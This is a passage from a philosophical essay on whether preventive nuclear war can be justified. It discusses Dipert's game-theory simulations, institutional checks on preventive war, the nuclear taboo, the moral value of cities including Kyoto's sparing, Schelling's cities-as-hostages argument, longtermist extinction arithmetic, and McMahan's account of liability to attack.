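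A government committed to attacking may still be in no hurry, but Shue warns that fear of a preventive attack could make it desperate enough to use its worst weapons at once. This is much more dangerous when the government already has nuclear weapons, which are the usual reason for considering a nuclear attack on it.

Suppose a state has overwhelming evidence that a neighbour will attack it and cannot be deterred, and that the neighbour's only weapons are in a remote bunker that ordinary bombs cannot destroy. A single small nuclear strike might still meet the conditions of Luban's exception if it would kill few people, but Russell and von Neumann had a much larger attack in mind.

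### Dipert's simulations

Dipert challenges the claim that permitting preventive war would lead to more war. He tested it with computer simulations based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to attack or hold back. Each does best by attacking an opponent who holds back, but both do better if neither attacks than if both do. When the same players meet repeatedly, a strategy called Tit-for-Tat, which copies the opponent's last move, often does very well.

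He compared a version of Tit-for-Tat that sometimes makes mistakes with a strategy that can also attack preventively:

| | Tit-for-Tat | Preventive strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Random attacks | 1–15% of the time | The same |
| Unilateral ceasefire after its own attack | 5–15% of the time | The same |
| Attack when the opponent is about to attack | Never on purpose | 10–90% of the time |
| Mistaken preventive attacks | None | 1–20% |
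| Otherwise | Copies the opponent's last move | The same |

Dipert ran tournaments between dozens of such strategies, each for thousands of rounds. The preventive strategies often beat Tit-for-Tat, and under some settings the total destruction to both players was lower than with any similar retaliatory strategy. But if much more than about 10% of preventive attacks were mistaken, total destruction rose, even when one player kept an advantage over the other.

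Dipert's simulations are a good answer to the claim that a general permission to attack preventively must, as a matter of logic, produce more destruction. Whether it would do so depends on how accurately states predict one another's moves, which his programs take as given. The preventive player has reliable information about the opponent's next move, or the one after, and the programmer sets how often that information is wrong. Getting such information is the main difficulty for real governments.

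Warnings of an attack are less likely to be right when attacks are rare. Suppose there is a 1% chance in any year that a rival is planning an attack, and that intelligence detects 90% of real plans and gives a false alarm in 1% of peaceful years. If states attack whenever they are warned, slightly more than half of preventive attacks will be mistakes. To bring that share down to 10%, false alarms would have to occur in only about one peaceful year in a thousand. Random attacks and retaliation are common in Dipert's game, so a warning there is much more likely to be right.

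A player in the game can also recover from a mistake because there are always more rounds, but a state might not get another round after a nuclear attack. Dipert says that the 10% threshold is highly sensitive to the payoffs, and he does not claim that the results settle what real states should do. The game also has only two players, so it cannot show what other states would do after watching a preventive attack succeed. A Tit-for-Tat player reacts only to its opponent's last move, so learning that the opponent has a preventive policy would not lead it to attack first, though it might lead a frightened government to do so.

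Dipert also argues, without relying on the simulations, that a state that promises never to strike first allows its enemies to build up their weapons undisturbed until the day they attack. This argument has some force against an enemy that cannot be deterred, which is the case he worries about. Against other enemies, deterrence is a much better option than preventive war for a state with second-strike capability.

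Dipert disagrees with Luban less than it seems, because he too tells a government to ask how much conflict there would be if every nation launched preventive wars in similar circumstances. He thinks a few kinds of preventive war would pass this test, but he wants to leave the conditions unspecified, while Shue thinks vague conditions are what make the policy dangerous.

### Asking permission first

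If governments judge badly when they act alone, others could check their judgment. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a way to do this in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004). A state that wanted to attack would first have to present its evidence to the United Nations Security Council and agree to an impartial review after the war. If the review found that the state had misstated the threat or used too much force, the state would face penalties. States that had wrongly opposed the attack could be penalised too. If the Council blocked the attack, the state could appeal to a coalition of democracies with similar procedures.

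Buchanan and Keohane anticipated that a powerful state might refuse to pay, so they suggested that it hand over assets in advance, as in the 1981 settlement of the Iran hostage crisis. Buchanan thinks the worry about a bad general practice shows only that states should be very cautious, which the institutions would ensure. According to Byrne, Buchanan thinks no past preventive war was justified.

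Banta (2018), in *Grasping neither war nor peace*, collects objections to the proposal. Some critics think that a body able to restrain great powers would have to be almost a world government. Others object that the coalition would give democracies special rights to decide on war. Luban likes the idea of such institutions but points out that they do not exist. Banta adds that the proposal neglects what happens after the war, when the defeated population may resent being attacked for what its government might have done.

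The proposal could work better for a raid on a reactor than for a nuclear first strike, which usually depends on surprise. A government that presented its evidence to the Security Council would give the enemy time to hide its weapons or use them, as Russell's ultimatum would have done. The Soviet Union could also have vetoed any proposal to attack it. Buchanan and Keohane cite the political scientist Inis Claude, who compared the veto to "a fuse in an electrical circuit" because it disables the Council when great powers are in sharp conflict. They offer a way around the veto, but one might prefer to keep it in a nuclear crisis.

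Penalties after the fact would not help much. No fund could compensate for millions of deaths, and a fine would not deter a government that believes it is saving its country from destruction.

### Is it irrational to follow the rule?

Posner considered one attack at a time. Quiggin replied that it would make no difference whether perfectly rational people judged acts or rules, because the best rules would be detailed enough to give the right answer in every case. Real people need simpler rules, and Quiggin thinks they need them especially for war, because people tend to think foreigners more malicious and less rational than they are, and to overestimate their own competence. He adds that the losses from war exceed the gains, so two rational sides would settle, and if they fight, at least one has probably miscalculated.

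Eve Garrard, commenting on his post, objected that people overestimate their competence whatever they decide, including when they decide not to fight, and mentioned the failure to intervene in Rwanda and Darfur. This is fair, but exaggerating the enemy's malice pushes governments towards preventive war and hardly ever away from it. A rule against preventive war corrects for that error.

Another commenter asked what would happen if Posner were right about a particular case. A government that followed Quiggin's rule would then refuse a war it ought to fight, and Quiggin would have to call this a success. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart made the same complaint about rule consequentialism in the 1950s, calling it "rule worship". If a rule is meant to save lives, it seems irrational to obey it when breaking it would save more.

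In *Preventive War, What Is It Good For?*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) accepts this reasoning. He argues that each war's consequences determine whether it is right, and that some exceptional preventive wars can be justified, although he condemns the invasion of Iraq. According to Byrne, he defends several Israeli attacks on perceived threats and calculates that American participation in the Second World War saved millions of lives in the long run.

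Even the Second World War is hard to assess on these terms. The philosopher Chris Bertram, commenting on Quiggin's post, guessed that a narrow count of lives would go against the British and French decision to declare war in 1939, though he thought this showed that the count was too narrow. The two judgments concern different decisions, but both require estimating what would have happened otherwise. An advocate of preventive nuclear attack has to make that estimate in advance.

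Sinnott-Armstrong also attaches conditions to preventive war. Byrne reports that he would permit it against a rogue state that threatened to use weapons of mass destruction, provided an impartial body approved it and the attacker would pay reparations if its intelligence proved wrong. So an act consequentialist can want much the same safeguards as a rule consequentialist, as long as they improve the results.

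In *Global consequentialism and the morality and laws of war*, Greaves (2016) argues that consequentialists should assess acts, laws and ways of making decisions separately, each by its results. They can therefore favour a strict law even though the best act may break it, and she leaves open what a person should do in that case.

This does not fully answer the charge of rule worship, since a government might somehow know that its case was a real exception. But the government must also count the effects of breaking the rule. *War and its consequences*, a later post on the same blog as Quiggin's, notes that deciding to go to war in one case can weaken generally desirable rules against war. Breaking a rule in secret might leave it intact, but a nuclear attack cannot be hidden.

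The calculation of expected deaths should include that effect. The hypothetical attack used earlier to test deterrence has 30 million expected deaths, compared with about 39 million for waiting fifty years. Suppose there is also a 0.2% yearly risk of a war between other countries that would kill 100 million people, and that the attack doubles this risk by making nuclear weapons seem more acceptable. The chance of such a war within fifty years then rises from about 10% to 18%. That adds nearly 9 million expected deaths, which cancels almost all of the advantage of attacking.

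Nobody knows whether the effect would be that large. The horror of the attack might even make other governments more careful. But an advocate of the attack cannot leave the effect out on the grounds that he is judging only one act.

### The norm against nuclear use

A nuclear attack would most obviously damage the rule against using nuclear weapons at all. The best-known account of this rule is the political scientist Nina Tannenwald's book *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). She asked why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea, in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991, although none of the enemies it was fighting could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Fear of retaliation does not seem enough to explain this. She argues that American leaders increasingly saw nuclear weapons as illegitimate, partly because of public opposition at home and abroad.

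On her account, the taboo did not exist in 1945 and grew slowly. When Truman said in November 1950 that the use of the bomb in Korea was under consideration, the alarmed British prime minister flew to Washington. In 1953 John Foster Dulles complained about the taboo and wanted to get rid of it. By 1991 American officials hardly considered using nuclear weapons.

Other scholars doubt that moral feeling explains so much of the restraint. T. V. Paul instead describes a tradition of non-use, which states maintain largely because breaking it would harm their reputations and set a dangerous precedent. In Korea, the United States also had military reasons for restraint, since it had few suitable targets and wanted to keep its bombs for a possible war with the Soviet Union.

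Public revulsion is also weaker than one might expect. In a survey experiment published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino described an imaginary war with Iran in which a nuclear attack on a city would kill two million civilians and save about 20,000 American soldiers. Nearly 60% of the Americans they surveyed approved of the attack. Those who approved were not making the lives-saved argument, since the attack would kill a hundred times as many people as it saved.

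Russia's nuclear threats during its war in Ukraine have strained the norm against nuclear use, but China and India, which Russia can't risk alienating, publicly opposed any use of nuclear weapons. Even if the norm rests on that kind of pressure rather than on revulsion, it can still save lives, and a successful preventive attack would still weaken it, because governments would see that a state could break the norm and gain from doing so.

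The objection works differently for 1948, when there was hardly a norm against using atomic bombs. The United States had used them three years earlier. Attacking the Soviet Union would have made it harder for such a norm to develop, and would have set a precedent for attacking any country that later built a bomb. The advisers who wanted President Johnson to attack China in 1964 could have cited that precedent, as could the Soviet officials who sounded out the Americans in 1969 about a strike on China's nuclear sites.

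## The value of cities and what counting lives leaves out

Under premise 5, the right act is the one with the fewest expected deaths. People who argue about bad estimates, deterrence or precedent can accept that measure and disagree only about the numbers. But wars destroy more than lives, so two wars with the same death toll can leave the world in very different conditions.

Cities complicate the count of lives for two unrelated reasons. A city may be worth more than the lives of the people in it, in which case a death toll understates the loss when it is destroyed. An enemy whose cities are still standing also has something left to lose, which gives him a reason to hold back.

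### Monuments in rubble

In a speech to the House of Lords in November 1945, which Lackey quotes, Russell said that when he walked past St Paul's, the British Museum and the Houses of Parliament, he pictured them as "heaps of rubble with corpses all round them". Yet a month earlier he had published his plan for an ultimatum, and Lackey observes that carrying it out would have meant doing to Moscow and Leningrad what the United States had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Anyone who counts the loss of the British Museum as well as the loss of life must also count the loss of the Hermitage in Leningrad.

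A city's hospitals, waterworks and food depots, and the staff who know how to run them, keep people alive. When these are destroyed, more people die in the following months, and a careful death toll includes those deaths. Kaysen's 1961 estimates covered only the first 72 hours, so they left these later deaths out. Survivors also suffer losses that no death toll includes, such as their universities, land registers and orchestras, and trades that took generations to learn. People born later lose the chance to see paintings and manuscripts that were destroyed.

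Killing a million people in one city and destroying everything in it seems worse than killing a million people in villages across a continent. The villagers' neighbours can carry on their way of life, but the city's neighbours could not carry on the city's. Buildings alone matter much less than people. Nearly everyone would rather a bomb destroyed an evacuated Paris than killed every Parisian and left the Louvre intact.

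In December 1943, during the Allied campaign in Italy, General Eisenhower ordered his commanders to respect historic monuments as far as the war allowed. He wrote that if they had to choose between destroying a famous building and sacrificing their own men, the men's lives counted infinitely more. People do risk their lives for buildings, so "infinitely" is too strong. In 2019, firefighters climbed into the burning towers of Notre-Dame in Paris to save the cathedral, although nobody was trapped inside. But Eisenhower's order suggests that the value of cities can count in addition to the number of deaths but can't replace it.

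Philosophers have given reasons to value a city for more than its use to people. In the 1986 essay *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, McMahan finds it plausible that a culture's continuing development has value apart from what it does for the people who live in it. Martin Coward's *Urbicide*, which draws on the war in Bosnia, argues that destroying a town's buildings also attacks the shared and mixed way of life they make possible. Neither writer says how many lives a city is worth, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

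### Why Kyoto survived

People who think a city can have special value often cite Kyoto. In May 1945 the committee choosing targets for the atomic bomb put Kyoto first. It had more than a million people, many of them working in war factories, and industries were moving there as bombers destroyed other cities. The scientists also favoured it because it was an intellectual centre, whose people would be better able to appreciate what the weapon meant. Von Neumann attended the committee's first meeting, in April, when Kyoto was already on the list of possible targets.

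Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had visited Kyoto in the 1920s. He told General Groves that he did not want it bombed, because it was the old capital and a centre of Japanese culture. Groves kept trying to change his mind. Stimson took the matter to President Truman, who agreed with him, and Nagasaki replaced Kyoto on the final list.

Stimson had mixed motives for sparing Kyoto. He wrote in his diary that the wanton act of bombing it would leave the Japanese too bitter to be reconciled with America, and might push them towards Russia. Writers in Kyoto's *Henry L. Stimson and His Visits to Kyoto in 1926 and 1929* (2025) suggests that he also felt guilty about the firebombing of other Japanese cities, which he had disliked but failed to stop. It adds that he was probably deceiving himself when he called Kyoto a civilian city and Hiroshima a military target. Kyoto was making war supplies,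 and perhaps 90% of the victims at Hiroshima were civilians.

So Kyoto is weaker evidence than it looks. Sparing it required almost no sacrifice from the United States, which had other cities to bomb, and nobody had to say how many lives its temples were worth. Nagasaki was also much smaller than Kyoto, so the change of target probably reduced the number of deaths. Stimson's decision still shows that a government can treat a city's culture as a reason not to destroy it, even during a brutal war.

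### When counting cities changes the answer

The invented attack described earlier kills 10 million people and is certain to prevent a war that would kill 100 million, so its break-even probability is 10%. Suppose the attack also destroys 20 cities and the later war would destroy 100.

Counting only cities favours attacking if the chance of the later war is above 20%. At 10%, waiting leads to an expected loss of 10 cities, while attacking leads to a certain loss of 20. At 90%, the expected loss from waiting rises to 90 cities.

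Combining the two measures requires deciding how many deaths the loss of a city is equivalent to. If each city counts as a million deaths, in addition to the people who die in it, the total loss is equivalent to 30 million deaths for the attack and 200 million for the later war, so the break-even probability is 15%. If the probability of the later war is between 10% and 15%, counting only deaths favours attacking, while counting cities as well favours waiting. But if the later war would destroy 400 cities, the break-even probability falls to 6%, below the 10% that comes from counting only deaths.

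Counting cities therefore helps the case for waiting only if the attack would destroy more cities per death than the later war would. That would have been true of the attack American planners considered in the late 1940s, so it looks worse by comparison once cities count. The Harmon committee's figures imply that it would have wrecked the target cities but left about nine tenths of their people alive, whereas a war with hydrogen bombs would have killed most of the people in the cities it destroyed. The difference is smaller than it seems, because a single early bomb wrecked only the centre of a large city, while a hydrogen bomb could flatten all of it.

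Each additional city lost may also do more harm than the one before. The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein found that the Japanese cities bombed in the Second World War had mostly regained their former rank in size within two decades. Those cities could draw on the rest of Japan and on American aid. If a country lost every large city in one week, no undamaged neighbour could send it engineers, doctors or money. If so, losing 100 cities is more than five times as bad as losing 20, which strengthens the case for preventing the later war. But an attack on seventy Soviet cities, many still rebuilding after the German invasion, would itself have come close to a loss of this kind.

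### Live hostages

Even an attacker who places no value on an enemy's museums has a reason to spare its cities. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling distinguishes brute force, which an army uses to take what it wants, from the power to hurt, which it uses to make someone else give way. Brute force works when an army uses it, but the power to hurt is "most successful when held in reserve", because an enemy who has already suffered all the harm an attacker can do has no reason to give in.

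Schelling writes, "Live captives have often proved more valuable than enemy dead." His example is Genghis Khan, who, according to a military historian, at first killed the peoples he defeated because he thought they could never be friends. Later he learned to march his captives in front of his army, so that anyone who resisted would have to kill their own relatives first.

In a later chapter, quoted at length in Isegoria's *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic* (2026), Schelling applies the same idea to nuclear war. If destroying a city now rather than in two days makes no decisive difference to the enemy's strength, destroying it now gives up the main threat that could bring him to terms. Schelling credits this idea to King Archidamus of Sparta, who told his countrymen some 2,400 years earlier to treat the Athenians' land as a hostage and spare it as long as possible,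 because desperate enemies are much harder to deal with.

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, made the idea official policy in a speech at the University of Michigan in June 1962. He said in *The No-Cities Doctrine* (McNamara, 1962) that if the Soviet Union launched a major attack on the Western alliance, the main aim should be the destruction of the enemy's forces, "not of his civilian population". The alliance would keep enough weapons in reserve to destroy Soviet society if driven to it. The Soviet government would then have "the strongest imaginable incentive" to spare Western cities.

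Schelling supported this, but he warned that the proposal treated two separate ideas as one. The first is to attack the enemy's weapons and destroy them before they can do harm, and the second is to spare the enemy's cities so that they can still be threatened. A government can have good reasons for doing either without the other.

Nearly everyone objected to McNamara's "no cities" policy. Schelling reports that peace campaigners accused him of making war acceptable, while military hardliners thought he was making it look soft to the Soviets. The French believed he had designed the policy to undermine their small nuclear force. Some analysts pointed out that it made sense only for the stronger side but needed the weaker side to cooperate. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech* (2011), McNamara soon played the idea down and turned to "assured destruction".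 His *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* of 1967 defined this as the ability to absorb an all-out attack and still damage the attacker until its society was no longer viable. The attacker's cities were still under threat, but McNamara no longer relied on sparing them after a war had begun.

### What an attack does to the hostages

McNamara was discussing a war that the Soviet Union had started. The hostage argument is also a serious warning to a state thinking of starting one. Before an attack, the enemy's government can protect its cities by holding fire. If the attack burns the cities and some of the enemy's weapons survive, the government no longer has that reason to hold back.

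In 1950, for example, the Soviet Union had a small number of bombs, probably hidden. McNamara said in 1962 that using a small nuclear force against a great power's cities would be suicidal. He meant the forces of America's allies, but the same was true of those first Soviet bombs. If the Soviet Union had dropped them on London or New York, it would have lost its own cities. If the United States had already destroyed Soviet cities, the Soviet Union would no longer have had that reason to spare London.

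Suppose, as before, that an attack kills 10 million people, has an 80% chance of working, and brings on a war that kills 100 million if it fails. The expected death toll is 30 million. Now suppose that an attack aimed only at weapons kills 5 million people and is just as likely to work. If it fails, there is an even chance that the enemy spares cities in return and few more people die. The expected death toll falls to 15 million and the break-even probability falls from 30% to 15%, so sparing cities makes the attack much easier to justify.

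But an even chance that the enemy spares cities is probably much too high. Schelling says the strategy would work best if the enemy understood what the attacker was hitting and what it was leaving alone, and kept control of its own forces. An attack on weapons would be noisy and would tend to disrupt the enemy's command, and the people underneath it would not always recognize it as an attack on weapons. It would also hurry the enemy, because a government that is losing its missiles by the hour may fire the rest while it still can. If that government would otherwise have paused to negotiate, Schelling concludes, the attack "would simply pull the trigger". If the chance that the enemy spares cities is only 10%, the expected toll of the limited attack is 23 million deaths.

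Attacking the enemy's government might disrupt its retaliation, but it might also kill the only people who could order the army to stop fighting. Schelling considers this a real dilemma and notes that victors have usually wanted an organised government to deal with on the other side. Those who hoped an atomic attack would defeat the Soviet Union quickly were relying on someone in Moscow surviving to surrender, and on the Red Army in Germany obeying him.

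A preventive attacker also faces a problem that McNamara did not. The laboratories, factories and ministries that could make the enemy dangerous later are mostly in cities, so an attacker that spares the cities leaves the enemy the means to rebuild, while one that destroys them loses its hostages. The attacker could threaten to destroy the cities if the enemy rearmed, but it could have made that threat without attacking at all. American officials, for example, could hold Soviet cities hostage in 1948, before Soviet bombs could threaten American cities.

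### Injuries, lost years and freedom

A death toll also leaves out the injured. Harmon's committee expected about 4 million of them on top of the 2.7 million dead. If five serious injuries count as much as one death, the harm done by the bombing rises by about 30%. But the later war would injure people too, and if it did so in the same proportion to deaths, the break-even probability would not change. Injuries would weigh against the early attack only if its weaker bombs left more people maimed for each one they killed, which seems likely.

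Counting years of life instead of deaths makes even less difference, because bombs dropped on cities kill people of all ages in both wars. Fallout is the exception, since someone who dies of cancer thirty years after an explosion might lose ten years of life, while someone who dies in the blast loses forty. A later war with thousands of hydrogen bombs would produce far more fallout, so counting years would reduce its toll slightly more than the preventive attack's.

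Freedom is harder to deal with, and it mattered more to the people who made the argument, including Russell. During the Cold War, people asked whether it was better to be "red or dead".

McMahan thinks "dead" is clearly worse, even for someone who cares about liberty. He argues that most people would find life under Soviet rule worth living, as most people who lived under it did. Someone who would rather die than live that way could still choose death, while a nuclear war would give no choice to the many who would rather live. He also argues that freedom would not survive the war. He cites the historian Michael Howard, who thought any government that emerged in America afterwards would have to be authoritarian, and that survivors would hardly notice the old differences between West and East.

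McMahan wrote this in 1983 about a war fought with tens of thousands of weapons. It is less persuasive about 1948, when Stalin was in power, his government had killed millions of its own people, and America would have survived if it had attacked. Freedom could then weigh heavily. Suppose that forty years of Soviet rule over 250 million Western Europeans would have made each year of their lives a tenth less worth living. The tenth is an invented figure, but it makes the loss equal to a billion years of life, or about 25 million deaths at forty years each. By this measure, an attack might be worth a great many deaths if it was certain to prevent Soviet rule and nothing else could.

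The attack would probably have put Western Europe under Soviet control, since the planners expected the Red Army to overrun it. If the attack had brought down the Soviet government, its subjects might have gained some freedom, but only under a foreign occupation of a ruined country. By the early 1950s Western Europe was free without any attack. Anyone who counts freedom as well as lives has to include both the freedom an attack would gain and the freedom it would destroy, and for 1948 this probably counts against attacking.

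### People who do not exist yet

McMahan also considers the argument that people who would risk their own lives to defend their country should be willing to risk a nuclear war. He replies that each person may accept the risk to their own life only because others will survive, and that this reason would not apply if the war killed everyone.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares peace with two nuclear wars, one that leaves only 1% of humanity alive and one that leaves nobody. He believes the difference between the two wars is "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the war with survivors, though most people think the opposite. The Earth will remain habitable for at least a billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If the survivors rebuild civilisation, nearly all of its history would still be ahead.

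The survivors may not rebuild. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* explains that the comparison assumes the remaining 1% eventually restore civilisation to something like its present level. Whether some tens of millions of scattered people can do that depends partly on how much survives of the libraries, workshops and skills that most countries keep in their cities, which is another reason to count cities separately.

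Parfit thought two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the vast amount of happiness that would never exist. Others, who care less about the sum of happiness than about the arts, the sciences and progress towards a just world, would regret losing the highest achievements of these kinds, which were probably still to come.

One can object that extinction harms only the people it kills, because people who never exist cannot miss anything. On this view, we owe future people freedom if they exist, but we do not owe them existence, so we should worry more about leaving them under Soviet rule than about their never existing. Drawing on Parfit, McMahan answers that Soviet world domination would change who met whom and when they had children, so within a few generations everyone alive would be someone who would not otherwise have been born. Those people,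 if their lives were worth living, could not complain that Soviet rule had made them worse off. Any objection to it on their behalf must therefore be impersonal, based on how good the world is, and by that standard it matters more that people exist at all.

McMahan argues that bringing people into existence can benefit them. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be wrong to have a child whose life would be nothing but misery, and the natural explanation is that this would be bad for the child. If a miserable existence can be bad for a person, a happy one can be good for them, and most people accept that there is some moral reason to do good.

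A critic might reply that an act cannot be wrong unless it is worse for somebody. McMahan rejects this, citing Parfit's case of a policy that gives small benefits to people now but slowly and greatly lowers the quality of life in later generations. Because the policy would also change who was born, it would be worse for nobody, yet it seems plainly wrong. Parfit (2017) later called such principles "deeply mistaken", given what our successors could achieve in the next million or billion years.

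However, the number of people who would never live does not fully explain why extinction is bad. If humanity could settle a second planet and chose not to, about as many people might never live as if it died out on the first, yet hardly anyone thinks the two are equally bad. McMahan's explanation is that extinction would also end the development of our culture and take much of the meaning out of the last generation's lives. So someone who extends the lives-saved argument to future people still has to count something besides lives.

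### Very small chances of losing everything

McMahan concluded that America should prefer giving up its nuclear weapons to keeping deterrence as it then was, though he left open that a much smaller arsenal might be better than either. A supporter of preventive attack could use the same premises to argue for war in 1948.

Suppose humanity would otherwise last another million years, a tiny fraction of the time Parfit allows, with ten billion people living in each century. That makes 100 trillion future people. If each counts as much as a person alive today, a one in a million chance of extinction is as bad as 100 million deaths, and killing 10 million people would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than one in ten million.

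This seems to strongly favour an early attack. All the American bombs of 1948 could not have ended the human race. A later war with tens of thousands of hydrogen bombs conceivably could, although even the worst nuclear winter that Xia and colleagues modelled would leave more than a tenth of humanity alive. If such a war had a one in a thousand chance of causing extinction, the expected loss would be equivalent to 100 billion lives. An attack that was certain to prevent the war would then save as many expected lives as it took if the chance of the war were one in ten thousand.

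But the attack could also change the risk of a later war of that size. If it raised that risk by one percentage point, perhaps because other governments copied it or a vengeful Soviet Union rearmed in secret, expected deaths would rise by a billion, a hundred times the number killed in the attack. Lowering the risk by one point would reduce expected deaths by the same amount. Nobody in 1948 could have known whether the attack would raise or lower the risk, or estimated the change to within even ten percentage points.

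An attacker with a large arsenal faces a further risk, because the attack might itself cause extinction. Suppose that it has an 80% chance of working and that failure brings on the later war at once, with its one in a thousand chance of ending humanity. The break-even probability then depends on a figure that no one could measure:

| Chance that the attack itself causes extinction | Break-even probability of the later war |
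|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 21% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 70% |

Counting the 10 million people who would die in the attack makes no visible difference to any row, which should make readers suspicious of the method. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, described a similar case in 2016 as a warning. In his example, the CIA tells the president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany has a one in a million chance of wiping out humanity with a doomsday weapon. On the figures above, the expected loss is 100 million lives, which is more than the population of Germany, so by this method, destroying the whole country would be justified.

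Critics of longtermism, the view that the far-future effects of our actions are among the most important things about them, have used such cases against it. *Response to Torres' "The Case Against Longtermism"*, which defends longtermism, says that extinction risk comes mainly from state militaries and large companies, and much less from individuals and small groups. That is a reasonable reply when the threat is a lone lunatic, but it does not help with a preventive nuclear attack, because the target is a state with a military.

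In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object to measuring catastrophe by the vast future value it would destroy. They say this rests on utilitarian and longtermist assumptions that most people do not share, and they think it undemocratic for a small field to speak for humanity on that basis. Their objection has particular force here, because the people killed in the attack would have had no say in whether to die for the sake of people in the year 500,000. But one can reject a calculation that counts 100 trillion future lives and still think, as Parfit's second group does, that the end of humanity would be far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

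An advocate of attack who accepts the large estimates of future lives must also apply them to every other option. An accidental war could cause extinction as easily as a deliberate one, so a better warning system that reduced the chance of extinction by one in ten million would do as much good as saving 10 million lives, without killing anyone. Giving future people more weight makes such measures more valuable and makes it harder to show that an attack would do better than all of them.

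## Whether numbers can justify killing innocent people

Suppose an advocate of attack is right that a later war is coming, that the attack would prevent it, that nothing gentler would work, and that fewer people would die in total. According to premise 5, the attack is then right. But most people reject this reasoning in other cases. Hardly anyone thinks a surgeon would be right to kill a healthy patient and give his organs to five dying ones, even though four more people would be alive as a result.

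The surgeon's victim would otherwise have lived, whereas many of the people killed in an early attack on the Soviet Union might have died in the later war anyway. It would be hard to say that the attack wronged them if it made everyone safer, but it would not. For example, an attack on a country of 200 million people might kill 10 million of the 30 million who live in the target cities. Without the attack, there might be a 40% chance of a later war that would kill 20 million people in the same cities and 30 million elsewhere. The attack would then halve the average citizen's risk of death, from 10% to 5%, but raise the risk for people in the target cities from about 27% to 33%. It would make the rest of the country safer at their expense and without their consent.

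### Losing one's protection

You may kill someone who is trying to murder you if you have to. Philosophers say he is liable to attack, meaning that he has done something that removes his moral protection, so a necessary and proportionate attack does not wrong him. In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, McMahan asks what the targets of a preventive war have done to become liable.

McMahan imagines a five-year-old boy whose rare combination of genes gives him a more than 99% chance of becoming a serial killer, whatever treatment he receives. The boy torments animals and bullies other children but has committed no crime. McMahan thinks that many people would reluctantly agree to lock him up for life. This would be more like quarantine than punishment. It would wrong the boy, and society would owe him compensation, perhaps a life as normal and happy as possible. So even a nearly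 certain forecast does not remove his protection, though other people's safety might outweigh it.

McMahan contrasts the boy with an enemy who plans to kill you next week, when an illness will leave you temporarily paralysed. You have read the plan in his diary, the police think you are deluded, and only one hospital can keep you alive. McMahan thinks you may kill the enemy now, although the attack is not imminent, because by planning the murder he has made himself responsible for your danger. McMahan thinks even a firm intention to kill you would be enough, if you could know about it.

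So McMahan does not object to early self-defence as such. A government planning a war of aggression is like the enemy with the diary. He thinks there is a very strong case for Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor, partly because he believes it killed nobody, although it killed eleven people.

But wars are mostly fought against soldiers, and soldiers in their barracks are more like the boy. They may know nothing of their leaders' plans, and some will have left the army before any war begins. McMahan concludes that preventive war can be just in principle but is "only very rarely justifiable in practice". States rarely have good enough evidence of a future attack, and even when they do, they can seldom strike only the people responsible for it.

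### Soldiers who have joined no plan

McMahan took up the problem of the soldiers again in *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, which lists four possible reasons for intentionally killing someone: the person deserves it, has consented to it, is liable to it, or must die to prevent a greater evil. Desert and consent hardly fit soldiers in peacetime. Killing to prevent a greater evil is justified only if the people saved substantially outnumber those intentionally killed. The deaths a preventive war would prevent are speculative, so they count for less than the deaths it would almost certainly cause. He thinks only nearly apocalyptic harms would be large enough to meet this condition.

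That leaves liability, and he now thinks that soldiers in barracks can be liable to attack on three conditions:

- they chose to be in the military, even if under pressure;
- they would obey an order to fight in an unjust war;
- their government will soon give that order unless someone stops it.

McMahan's argument relies partly on the case of a careful driver on her way to the cinema. A freak event sends her car towards a pedestrian, who can save himself only by killing her. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill her even though she is blameless, because she chose an activity with a small known risk of killing somebody. Joining an army carries a similar risk, and soldiers kill on purpose.

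McMahan admits that not everyone will agree about the driver. She and the pedestrian both seem innocent, and one could think she has simply been unluckier. He also accepts that soldiers who joined under duress are less liable than volunteers.

If he is right, some early attacks are easier to justify than his first paper suggested. His example is a Syrian army unit that will receive orders in the morning to attack neighbourhoods in Hama. He thinks someone who knew this could justifiably attack the unit during the night.

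The war that Russell and von Neumann expected was years away, and there was no good evidence that Stalin had decided on it. Many of the people who would have fought in it were still at school in 1948. McMahan says that pupils who will be conscripted later are not liable to attack, because they have not yet made any choice that explains why they may become a threat.

### The people in the city

The case against bombing a city is much simpler, because most of the victims would not be liable to be killed. Of the 2.7 million people the Harmon committee thought the planned attack could kill, a few might have been liable, such as any officials who were planning aggression and perhaps the designers of the weapons. Some just-war theorists would add workers in arms factories, at least while they were at work. Even if one victim in ten had been liable, which seems far too many, about 2.4 million would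 not have been. They would have included schoolchildren, pensioners and prisoners of the government the attack was meant to stop.

An advocate could reply that the inhabitants shared responsibility for their government because they put up with it. Soviet citizens could not vote Stalin out, and they risked a labour camp by objecting. Paying taxes and going to work help a government fight, but if that were enough to make someone a legitimate target, nearly every adult in every country with an army would be one, including those in the attacking country.

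### Discrimination and proportionality

Just-war theory, the tradition of thought about when and how states may fight, has two tests for acts of war. McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, explains that discrimination forbids intentionally killing noncombatants. Proportionality requires that the good an act is meant to achieve outweigh the harm it might cause, allowing for the probability of each. He thinks a strike meant to punish a city clearly fails discrimination, and most other uses of nuclear weapons would be too destructive to be proportionate. A limited strike on a remote military base might pass both tests if it was unlikely to lead to a larger war.

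A nuclear bomb aimed at a weapons laboratory in the middle of a city is a harder case. One test of whether the attacker intends the civilian deaths is whether the attack would serve its purpose equally well if the rest of the city were empty. An attack on the laboratory would, so some philosophers would call the deaths a foreseen side effect. Others answer that anyone who chooses to use such a weapon also chooses the deaths. McMahan notes that there is no generally accepted test for what counts as intended.

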